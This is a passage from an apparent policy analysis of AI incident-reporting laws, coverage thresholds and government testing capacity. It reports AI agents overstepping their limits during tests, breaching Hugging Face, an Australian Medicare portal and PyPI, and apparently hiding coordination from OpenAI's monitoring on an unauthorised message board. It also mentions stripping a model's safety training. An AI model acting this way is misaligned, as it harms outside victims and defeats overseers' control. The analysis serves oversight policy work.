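SB 53 was in force, but three of the four kinds of incident it covers clearly do not fit. Nobody stole the weights of an OpenAI model, the attack is not known to have injured anyone, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. The fourth kind is deception. METR found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. California could argue that the agents were hiding their work from OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI could answer that using an unauthorised channel is not in itself deception.

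The exclusion for testing might not help OpenAI. It covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI says this test prompted the models to pursue "advanced exploitation". The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. An attack by hundreds of agents on a real company is fairly good evidence of that, but no court has interpreted that requirement.

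The same argument would arise in New York and Illinois because their laws use the same definition, although neither law was in force in July. New York's RAISE Act also applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It would probably cover GPT-5.6 Sol once New Yorkers could use it, but it might not cover an unreleased model that OpenAI tested elsewhere.

The FRONTIER Act would settle most of this dispute. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm, and that one of those three is loss of control. In a statement reposted by Capitol Releases, Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, cited the escape as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Officials would have learned of the escape under the bill, but Trahan's summary describes reports to the Under Secretary and to state attorneys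 general who ask for them, not to the public.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover the breach that helped inspire it, because the breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The second reason is weaker if Tom's Hardware is right that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, because OpenAI had already begun offering that model to customers.

The exclusion for testing might not apply either. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which does not fit an attack on another company's servers well. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that the agents were still working on their test when they reached Hugging Face. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a model affects a system outside the test.

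The AI Incident Reporting Act handles testing better. It excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, but only if the model is not in production and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in production. GPT-5.6 Sol was apparently in production, so OpenAI probably could not have used the exclusion for that model. OpenAI would have had to report the breach by July 27 if the Secretary had already designated its models as covered.

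In Europe, the dispute over whether the AI Act applies to models under test affects this case too. OpenAI's early notice to the Commission appears to have met the Code's five-day deadline, if the five days began on July 20. The Commission believes OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems escape in May, which suggests it would also treat the Hugging Face breach as reportable.

### The Medicare portal

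The second case began in June, when OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and reported it to the government on September 10. OpenAI took longer to notice the access than to report it, but none of the deadlines in the table applies to the time it took to notice.

The next table shows when each deadline would have expired if the law had covered the event. For Medicare, the table assumes that OpenAI learned of the access on August 31, the latest possible date.

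| Deadline | Hugging Face, if the clock started on July 20 | Medicare portal, at the latest |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | July 23 | September 3 |
| 5 days (EU Code, cybersecurity breach) | July 25 | September 5 |
| 7 days (AI Incident Reporting Act) | July 27 | September 7 |
| 15 days (California, AI Kill Switch Act) | August 4 | September 15 |

A report on September 10 would have met only the 15-day deadline, and only if OpenAI had learned of the access on August 26 or later.

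Under SB 53, however, OpenAI probably had no reporting deadline, because access to a portal does not physically injure anyone, even if it exposes medical records. The state would again have to rely on the deception clause, and would need evidence that the agents had deceived OpenAI. Unauthorised access alone would not be enough. New York and Illinois would have the same difficulty. The FRONTIER Act would cover the event if it amounted to a loss of control, and the AI Kill Switch Act would cover it if it took place outside structured testing. The AI Incident Reporting Act fits best because it mentions attempts to obtain unauthorised access to systems.

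In Europe, the duty to disclose could depend on what the agents accessed. If they reached patients' records, the Commission might call the incident a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI could reply that the AI Act concerns risks to the EU and that an Australian portal is outside its scope.

Even a law that covered the access might not have helped Australia. The state laws and the federal bills direct incident reports to American officials, and none gives a foreign victim a general right to be told about an attack. Australia's data-breach law puts the duty to notify mainly on the organisation that holds the data, which cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. A simple improvement would be to require the developer to tell the owner of the affected system as soon as it safely can.

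### Why injury, testing and discovery matter so much

Other developers have had similar trouble. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code, and the package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches during tests. Representative Lieu was already citing unauthorised hacks by advanced models on August 6 as a reason to pass his bill that year, according to *AI kill switch bill needs be passed*, from his office.

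If the duty to disclose required physical injury, nearly all of these events would go unreported. That requirement makes much less sense for a law meant to give warning than for one that decides whom to punish, where injured people have the strongest claim. An agent that breaks into a software library may have escaped through the same weakness as one that later breaks into a hospital, and officials would want to know about the library break-in before the hospital is attacked.

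A broad exclusion for testing has a similar effect. Developers need room to provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a law that made them report every success would punish thorough testing. But tests also include developers' most dangerous experiments, often run with fewer safeguards. The duty to disclose should therefore depend on whether the effects stayed inside the test. A developer should not have to report that a model attacked a simulated hospital as instructed, but it should have to report an attack on a real one, because intending only a test does not reduce the harm to the hospital.

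The event that starts a disclosure deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. California's 15 days run from discovery, a term the state never defined. Illinois starts the period when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company could not gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. New York's wording is less clear because it allows 72 hours from a determination "or" from learning such facts, and a developer could argue that it may choose the later date.

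The difference could have mattered in July. California alleges that OpenAI missed signs of escaping agents for weeks. If a court decided that employees had learned enough by July 13, a 72-hour deadline would have passed on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. But even the Illinois rule requires the developer to learn the facts, so records that nobody reads may not trigger the deadline.

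### The incentive not to look

A duty to disclose incidents gives companies a reason not to look for them. A company that searches its old records may find incidents that each bring a deadline, a fine or a lawsuit, while one that keeps poor records avoids all three and looks safer. California's complaint against OpenAI now includes the company's own count of its losses of control, and another developer might conclude that it would be better off not counting its own.

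Developers still have good reason to count their agents' escapes. A developer that doesn't know its agents are escaping cannot stop them, and the victim may find out first, as Hugging Face did. But a reporting law should not burden developers that count escapes more than those that don't.

The AI Incident Reporting Act tries to solve the problem by protecting developers that report incidents. Courts could not admit a developer's report as evidence against that developer, and governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. Officials could still use the report to respond to a danger, and they could sue over the same event if they learned the facts independently.

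The bar on using reports as evidence is reasonable because it removes much of the fear of reporting, but the bar on using them for regulation goes too far. If several reports showed that one company's test environments kept failing, officials could act against an immediate danger but might be unable to use the reports to impose a lasting rule on that company. Congress could remove the bar on regulation and still keep reports from being used as evidence.

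Protection also gives a company little reason to look for incidents if it would face no penalty for missing them. A duty to monitor would address this more directly. Regulators could then penalise a developer for failing to keep or check its records, even if nobody could prove exactly when it should have noticed a particular breach. OpenAI requested a rule of this kind in August as a change to SB 53.

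### How broad an early report should be

The strongest argument for broad reporting is that no single developer sees the whole pattern of incidents. Anthropic's breaches began in April, and OpenAI's RubyGems escape was in May. If the companies had noticed and reported these promptly, officials could have warned others to check their test environments before July. FAS, a science policy group, has proposed a hub that would collect reports of hazards, including dangerous capabilities, as well as confirmed harms. *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, a bill before the House, would have NIST run a voluntary programme and a national database for flaws in AI systems.

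The worry about overload is partly right. If five developers each reported 80 losses of control, an agency would receive 400 reports and would have to separate the harmless ones from any like the Hugging Face incident. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the choices that California must make early. But an agency can manage 400 short notices. It could investigate the few that affected outside systems and ask for monthly totals of the rest.

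Leaks are a more serious problem, because a report may describe an unrepaired flaw or a way around a model's safeguards. The risk depends heavily on how detailed the report is. California's reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Reports under the AI Incident Reporting Act would include any known attack method, vulnerability and failed safeguard. If the danger were imminent, the Secretary would also have to inform ten congressional leaders within 48 hours. These leaders need to know about the danger, but most don't need to know how to exploit it.

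A two-stage report would reduce both problems. A developer could send a short notice within 72 hours whenever a model affected an outside system without permission or somebody gained access to its weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. After containing the problem, the developer could send the technical details only to officials who could use them. Developers could hold capability findings for a regular report unless the findings pointed to an immediate danger. The federal task force could adopt this approach for the reporting system it is building, since its warning to developers about late reports, as quoted by Stan, does not specify a number of days.

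Developers should also not be the only source of reports. California, New York and Illinois all let members of the public report a critical safety incident. Hugging Face could have done so once it knew what had attacked it, without waiting for OpenAI to finish its investigation. The laws require officials to review developers' reports but only permit them to review reports from the public. Requiring them to review a report from the victim of an attack would be an easy change, and it would start the inquiry even when the developer had not been looking for an incident.

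## Where to set the threshold: computing power, revenue or capability

A developer has to report an incident only if the law covers both the developer and its model. Legislators have based coverage on the computing power used to train the model, the developer's revenue, the model's capabilities, or a mixture of these. A badly set threshold can burden a start-up whose models are harmless, or leave out a small company whose model can hack into a hospital's computers.

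### The tests in force and proposed

Most American laws and bills set the computing threshold at 10^26 operations. This figure matches the one in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both use it. New York first combined it with a training-cost test, but the rewritten act (New York State Senate, 2026) follows California's definitions. The European Union set its threshold ten times lower.

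| Law or proposal | Status | Training compute | Money | Capability or other test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Above 10^25, by presumption | None | Commission may designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Above 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | From January 1, 2027 | Above 10^26 | Same as California | None |
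| SB 315 (Illinois) | From January 1, 2027 | Above 10^26 | Same as California | None |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | In force | At least 10^26 | None for the safety duties | State-of-the-art technology, and potential for broad and serious impact |
| Executive Order 14409 | In effect, voluntary | None published | None | Classified cyber benchmark |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Above 10^26 | Large: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. Very large: $5 billion and $10 billion. Both over 36 months | None |
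| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, since split up | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million for every developer | None |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Bill | Above 10^26, or the cost test | Computing cost above $100 million | None |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Advocacy proposal | None | $100 million a year on training compute, or $500 million a year in AI revenue | None |
| Original RAISE Act | Replaced | Above 10^26, and the cost test | Computing cost above $100 million | Lower cost test for distilled models |

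Whether a law joins its tests with "and" or "or" matters as much as the numbers. Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that a system must meet all three Korean conditions, so a dangerous model below 10^26 operations is exempt from the safety duties. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model also had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs to be covered.

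SB 3444, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, joins its threshold criteria with "or", so it covers more models. But it would protect developers from liability for severe harms if they published a safety protocol and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A company might therefore want to meet that threshold.

### How to estimate training compute

Developers rarely publish the number of operations they used. Outsiders can estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from:

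training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. For each training token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change, for a total of about six. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only these active parameters count.

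Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 500 billion × 33 trillion = 9.9 × 10^25 operations, 1 percent below the American threshold of 10^26. A developer that wanted to avoid the law could stop training there, although any later fine-tuning would count towards the total.

A model with 49 billion active parameters reaches the European threshold of 10^25 operations after training on about 34 trillion tokens, but it would need 340 trillion to reach California's threshold of 10^26. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the world's stock of usable public human text at around 300 trillion tokens. A developer of models this size could therefore train on that entire stock and still not qualify as a frontier developer in California.

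The formula covers only ordinary training on text. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever worked. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes another six. If the 500-billion-parameter model generated 10 trillion tokens and learned from all of them, it would use a further 4 × 10^25 operations, bringing its total well above 10^26.

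A developer can also calculate the number of operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time and their speed. Suppose each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an Nvidia H100. Reaching 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips.

At $1.44 per chip-hour, the run would cost $100 million. *SB 53 FAQs*, which describes an earlier draft of the California bill, cites expert estimates that a run of this size would cost "in the high tens of millions". At that price, a model could have passed 10^26 operations but fallen outside the original RAISE Act because its training cost less than $100 million. The act would have valued the computing at average published US cloud prices when training began, whatever the developer had paid. A fall in cloud prices could therefore have exempted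 a model that was just as risky as one the act covered.

### The case for compute

A developer has to reserve its chips before a training run starts, so with a compute threshold it can tell whether a law will apply while it still has time to prepare. De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict this before training finishes. De Mooy also lists as advantages that compute is measurable and tied to expensive hardware. A training run on a laptop cannot reach 10^26 operations.

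Compute is also a reasonable rough guide to capability, because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable than models of the same period trained with less. Few measures work better for a legislator who wants to cover a handful of models out of thousands without testing them all.

A computing-power threshold should also be hard to dispute, since a regulator with access to training logs and cloud bills could check the developer's arithmetic. Outsiders without that access have disagreed sharply about whether any models are over the line. Brookings wrote that no current model met California's threshold, though it also counted five to eight companies as falling under the law. *SB 53 FAQs* said OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed it. Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI* reported that in January 2026 South Korean officials believed no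 existing model met their standard. Crowell & Moring reports that a handful of models exceed 10^26 today.

South Korea's extra conditions explain part of the disagreement, and publication dates may explain more of it. But the main reason is probably that companies keep the figures secret. California could fix this by requiring each developer above the threshold to say so publicly, which would reveal very little.

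### How a dangerous model can stay below the line

De Mooy calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". One of her objections is that training steps after the main run can use little computing power yet change what a model can do. The American laws count these steps toward the total; SB 53, for example, includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But a step that adds little to the total can still greatly change the model's capabilities.

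In 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave an unusually clear measurement of how much a small amount of extra training can improve a model. Its V3 model had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning for 198 hours on 512 chips, using less than 4 percent of the chip-hours it had spent on V3. The model's score on a mathematics competition for strong high-school students rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. Its total training computation was still far below both 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The test measured mathematics rather than hacking, but nothing about the method limits it to mathematics.

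A developer can also distil a large model into a small one by training the small one on the large one's outputs. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* gives OpenAI's o3-mini as an example of the smaller, cheaper models that developers make this way, and notes that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling ChatGPT. Distillation can take very little computing power. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

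Under the original RAISE Act, a model distilled from a frontier model would itself have counted as a frontier model if its own computing cost exceeded $5 million. This clause would have covered a serious commercial effort but not the 26-minute distillation, nor a model whose teacher was below the main thresholds. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act dropped the clause along with the cost test, so New York now counts only the computing that went into training.

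Whether the teacher model's computation counts depends on the law. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data as training compute. If a teacher with 500 billion active parameters generated a trillion tokens for a smaller model, that would add about 10^24 operations to the smaller model's total under the EU Act. California's SB 53 lists the original training run and later modifications but does not mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue that the teacher's computation is excluded there.

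None of these laws counts the computing used to run a model, although it can greatly affect what the model can do. When UK AISI gave Mythos Preview 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated network, the model was still improving when it reached that limit. For a model with 500 billion active parameters, 100 million tokens take about 10^20 operations, a millionth of the American training threshold. An attacker could use a hundred times as many and still use only a ten-thousandth of the threshold. A law can hardly limit this computing before release, because users choose how much to use, but testers can allow a large number of tokens when they measure what a model can do.

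Other companies can change a model after its developer publishes the weights. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Volkov removed the safety training from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 30 minutes on a single chip. Under the California and New York acts, the computing for the original run counts towards the modified model's total, so the modified model can still be a frontier model. But a company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. Somebody who strips the safeguards from a published frontier model therefore has no duties under either act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that New York leaves out companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them.

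Europe and South Korea try to cover the larger changes to existing models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. South Korea's guidelines apply when a company retrains at least a third of the parameters, or when fine-tuning changes the system's scope or risks. The Korean rule is harder to apply but more closely tied to risk, because the European threshold would miss a change that removes a model's safeguards for a few dollars.

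Training also becomes more efficient every year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continues, in a little over two years a developer could use 10^25 operations to match a model that now takes 10^26. With the paper's uncertainty range of five to 14 months per halving, this could take from about a year and a half to four years. A threshold fixed at 10^26 would then miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

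Anthropic's comparisons after the June export order suggest that this problem has already begun, since its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit as Fable 5. But that was only one exploit, and a broader study of whether compute predicts hacking skill would need many models' training figures, which developers mostly keep secret.

The think tank ITIF calls compute thresholds "blunt" in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) and prefers oversight based on performance. The criticism is fair if a law treats every model above the threshold as dangerous. It has less force against SB 53, under which a developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model mostly just has to publish a report. A government can use compute to decide which developers to question, as long as nobody assumes that models below the threshold are safe.

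### What revenue tests include and miss

A revenue test spares companies paperwork they could not afford. Writing a safety framework, arranging an annual audit and answering regulators might take a dozen specialists. That cost would be minor for OpenAI but significant for a start-up with 30 employees. In California, a developer with little revenue still has to report incidents and publish a basic release report, but it is exempt from the framework and risk summary requirements.

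The California Assembly committee analysis lists an increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that it may then need to pass more legislation.

SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue and that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. Meta could give its models away and still be a large developer because of its advertising revenue. A minority investment would not usually make two companies affiliates, so Amazon's revenue does not count toward Anthropic's total merely because Amazon holds shares in Anthropic.

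A revenue test misses a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence had no product on the market when investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025. A company like that could train a model using more than 10^26 operations and never count as a large developer under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. The draft Great American AI Act would have excluded it altogether, because it defined a frontier developer as having more than $50 million in revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out.

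Revenue is also a poor measure for a developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. The developer may earn little even if millions of people use the model, and its low revenue would exempt it from the heavier duties. Yet the model may be more dangerous than a paid service, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can cut off their access.

A revenue threshold can also take effect late. The state laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company that earned its first $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. By then it might have released several models.

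The FRONTIER Act adds a spending test to address these problems. The U.S. House text counts money spent on developing, training, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for it, and the totals are checked every month. But a company counts as a large developer only if it has at least $1 billion in spending *and* more than $50 million in revenue. A laboratory with $3 billion in spending and no sales would still have only the basic duties. Replacing "and" with "or" would cover it, though Congress might then want a higher revenue figure to avoid bringing in much smaller companies.

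Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed covering companies that meet either a test based on spending on training compute or a revenue test, CNA reported. A company that spends heavily on training compute would be covered even if it had no sales. The revenue test counts only sales of AI products and services, so a developer's advertising income would not count toward it.

South Korea uses revenue for a narrower purpose. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* explains that a foreign AI company without an office in Korea may need a local representative if its total revenue is at least 1 trillion won, about $662 million. AI revenue of 10 billion won or a million daily Korean users would also be enough. The user test is useful because it can cover a free service that earns little.

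### Testing a model to see whether it needs a test

A capability threshold comes closest to what legislators care about. If the law is meant to prevent cyberattacks, it seems sensible to cover the models that are good at them, however much they cost to train. But this approach is circular, because somebody has to evaluate the model to find out whether the law requires an evaluation.

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA cannot score a model on its classified benchmark until the developer submits the model. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* contrasts this secret test with the EU's public criteria. An American developer can run its own cyber tests, but it may not know whether they resemble the government's.

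A compulsory version would have to decide who runs the preliminary test. If the developer does, it has an incentive to test lightly. Under South Korea's rules, for example, the developer must submit its safety documents within three months of determining whether a system meets the conditions, so much depends on when it makes that determination and how thoroughly it checks. If the government runs the test, it already needs the access that the threshold was supposed to justify.

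Capability scores are also less exact than they look. UK AISI's first test of Mythos Preview produced three complete attacks in ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. If a law covered models that succeeded at least half the time, this test could not establish whether it covered Mythos Preview. Narrowing the estimate to within 10 percentage points would take about 80 attempts, or 8 billion tokens at the institute's budget per attempt.

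The tester must also choose the tools, the instructions and the amount of computing power, and each can change the score. A legislature could specify these in the law, but developers might then train their models to score low under those conditions. If the tester chooses them instead, a company will find it harder to predict whether its model will meet the threshold, and so harder to plan a release. A developer whose model is near the threshold could prepare as if the law covers it.

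### Screening in two stages, and designation

De Mooy's remedy is to screen models with an easily applied public measure and then test their capabilities. The government would publish the screening criteria, based on compute or on broad categories of ability, so that developers knew when to expect a review. Its detailed benchmarks could stay classified. Officials would also consider changes made after training, how many people would use the model and whether the developer planned to publish the weights.

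Using training compute to decide which models must take a preliminary test removes most of the circularity of a capability threshold, because a developer would have to submit a model for testing without anyone first showing that it was dangerous. Congress could set the compute threshold fairly low, perhaps at 10^25 operations, if the test were short and only models that showed dangerous capabilities faced heavier duties. A company whose model did poorly at hacking and weapons tasks would be delayed by a few days.

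The threshold can vary by type of model. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This was sensible because a specialised biology model can be much smaller than a chatbot and still help somebody design a pathogen.

Some dangerous models would still fall below any reasonable threshold, so a regulator may also need the power to designate models individually. The AI Act lets the European Commission place a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations in the systemic-risk category, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach. The Act presumes a high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The provider can ask for a reassessment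 after six months.

Designation works best for a model already on the market, where the panel's experts can try it and users can report problems, and badly for a secret model, about which officials would have little evidence. Designation also gives officials more discretion, so a developer should receive the reasons for the decision and have a chance to answer them. A developer can at least learn from the Commission's criteria what kind of evidence matters.

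### Revising the numbers

California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large developer. It has to consider how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The present definition is weak on verification because outsiders cannot see a developer's training records. All three would count against a classified capability test.

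The department can only recommend changes, so any change needs a new statute. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a large developer by regulation. *SB 53 FAQs* notes that he could not have used this power to bring in less well-resourced companies or those far behind the frontier. The legislature removed the power during the same bargaining that raised the revenue figure. Its removal protects companies from a sudden change but may leave the state with an outdated number for a year or more.

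The FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and give at least 180 days' notice of an increase. According to the bill, the thresholds should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. But if efficient training made smaller models dangerous, the Under Secretary could not lower the thresholds to cover them.

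It makes sense to allow increases in the threshold because many of the models above it could be ordinary by 2030. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which would mean more than one new model a week. The Under Secretary could reasonably stop asking for detailed reports on models that other developers had already surpassed.

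But the computing power that marks a model as advanced can rise while the amount needed to build a dangerous one falls. Authority to raise the threshold addresses only the first trend. Congress could let the Under Secretary raise or lower the threshold, with the same notice and a requirement to publish the evidence. It could also keep a low threshold for incident reports, which take little work when nothing has gone wrong, and a higher one for audits.

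### Four developers compared

Four imaginary companies show how differently the tests work.

**The big seller** trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells it worldwide. It earns $20 billion a year and has spent $15 billion on AI over three years.

**The quiet laboratory** trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own research. The laboratory has no revenue or corporate owner and spends $1 billion a year, mostly on training compute.

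**The open publisher** trains a model with 49 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. It lets anyone download the weights and earns $10 million a year.

**The modifier** is a software company that earns $2 billion a year from AI products. It takes a published model that another developer trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and uses another 10^24 operations to make it excellent at finding security flaws.

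| | Big seller | Quiet laboratory | Open publisher | Modifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Yes | Probably not, while the model stays off the market | Yes | No, under the one-third guideline |
| California and New York | Yes, all duties | Basic duties only | No | No |
| Illinois | Yes, all duties | Basic duties only | No | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, highest tier | Basic duties only | No | Unclear |
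| South Korea | Yes, if state of the art and of broad impact | Probably not, while it provides the model to nobody | No | Possibly, if it changed the risks and the system meets all three conditions |
| Executive Order 14409 | Depends on the cyber score | Depends on the cyber score | Depends on the cyber score | Depends on the cyber score |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal | Yes | Yes, through spending | No | Probably, through AI revenue |

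Any of the three thresholds, whether computing power, revenue or capability, can reach a developer with large sales. A laboratory that has no revenue and uses its model only internally would not have to submit summaries of internal risk, because the states require them only from large developers, and a company without revenue does not qualify as one. It would have to report a critical safety incident, but officials would otherwise have no reason to learn about the model.

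Europe's lower compute threshold would cover the open publisher, while the American ones would not, even if its model turned out to be good at cyberattacks. At a typical $2 per chip-hour, the publisher's training run would cost about $17 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Because a stricter threshold could burden many harmless companies of this size, a short preliminary test would be a more suitable requirement than a full audit.

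The modifier may be selling the best hacking tool of the four, but the American state laws probably don't cover it because another company paid for most of the training. The original developer would have assessed its own model before publishing it, but not the specialised version. A legislature could cover the modifier by adopting the part of South Korea's rule that depends on a change in risk, and applying it only to models that were above the compute threshold before they were modified. The modifier would then have to test its version for the abilities it had deliberately improved.

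## Who is able to carry out the tests

The power to compel a test is useful only if the tester can find what the model is capable of. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security-testing firm Irregular, found that OpenAI's model could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. On December 1, UK AISI reported that the same model had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every run it completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The two testers used different targets and may not mean the same thing by "hardened", so both could be right, but an official who had seen only the first result would have worried less about the model.

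### Money and staff

UK AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. In October the British government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

CAISI has far less money than the British institute. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer, which also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, finds that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's money and more than three times its staff. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), which counts only the $10 million, puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's.

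CAISI's shortage of money mostly makes it hard to hire people. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to join CAISI for "tours of duty". Obernolte's bill to give CAISI a statutory basis would provide $20 million a year, though he thinks CAISI will need about $100 million.

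Tours of duty would bring in people who know how the newest models work, but some would later want jobs at the companies they had tested. Britain's institute has the same difficulty. Its leaders include former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it would probably know much less without them.

### How CAISI lost influence

CAISI's problems in 2026 were more political than technical. Transformer describes the center's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But in April the White House removed its new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The administration has renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

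In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials were upset because they thought the order had given CAISI's existing work to a new group. The agencies finished their framework in August, but the Associated Press found in November that CAISI was still not publishing its research.

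Partners publish some of its work. UK AISI posted a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released in October.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention. Both could happen, and the public might then learn less from CAISI than before, even though it had more money.

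Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or it may have shared its findings only in private.

The British institute depends on the US government too. In September the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The institute published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in December, so the request did not end its access completely.

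### Private verifiers and security clearance

MeriTalk reports that Representative Gottheimer, who wants the NSA to do the testing, says private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Testers need clearance for tests that involve classified weaknesses, but not for checking whether an ordinary user can get past a model's safeguards through conversation. His point about capacity is less convincing, because CAISI also lacks capacity and the NSA does not publish what it could spend on this work.

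The case for private verifiers starts with the salaries Kratsios mentioned. A private firm can pay market rates and charge developers for the work, while Congress would have to appropriate the money every year. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful and their behaviour becomes harder to explain. Closely following several developers' models would take more people than CAISI has. Even UK AISI had help from a private security company, SpecterOps, in building its hardest test.

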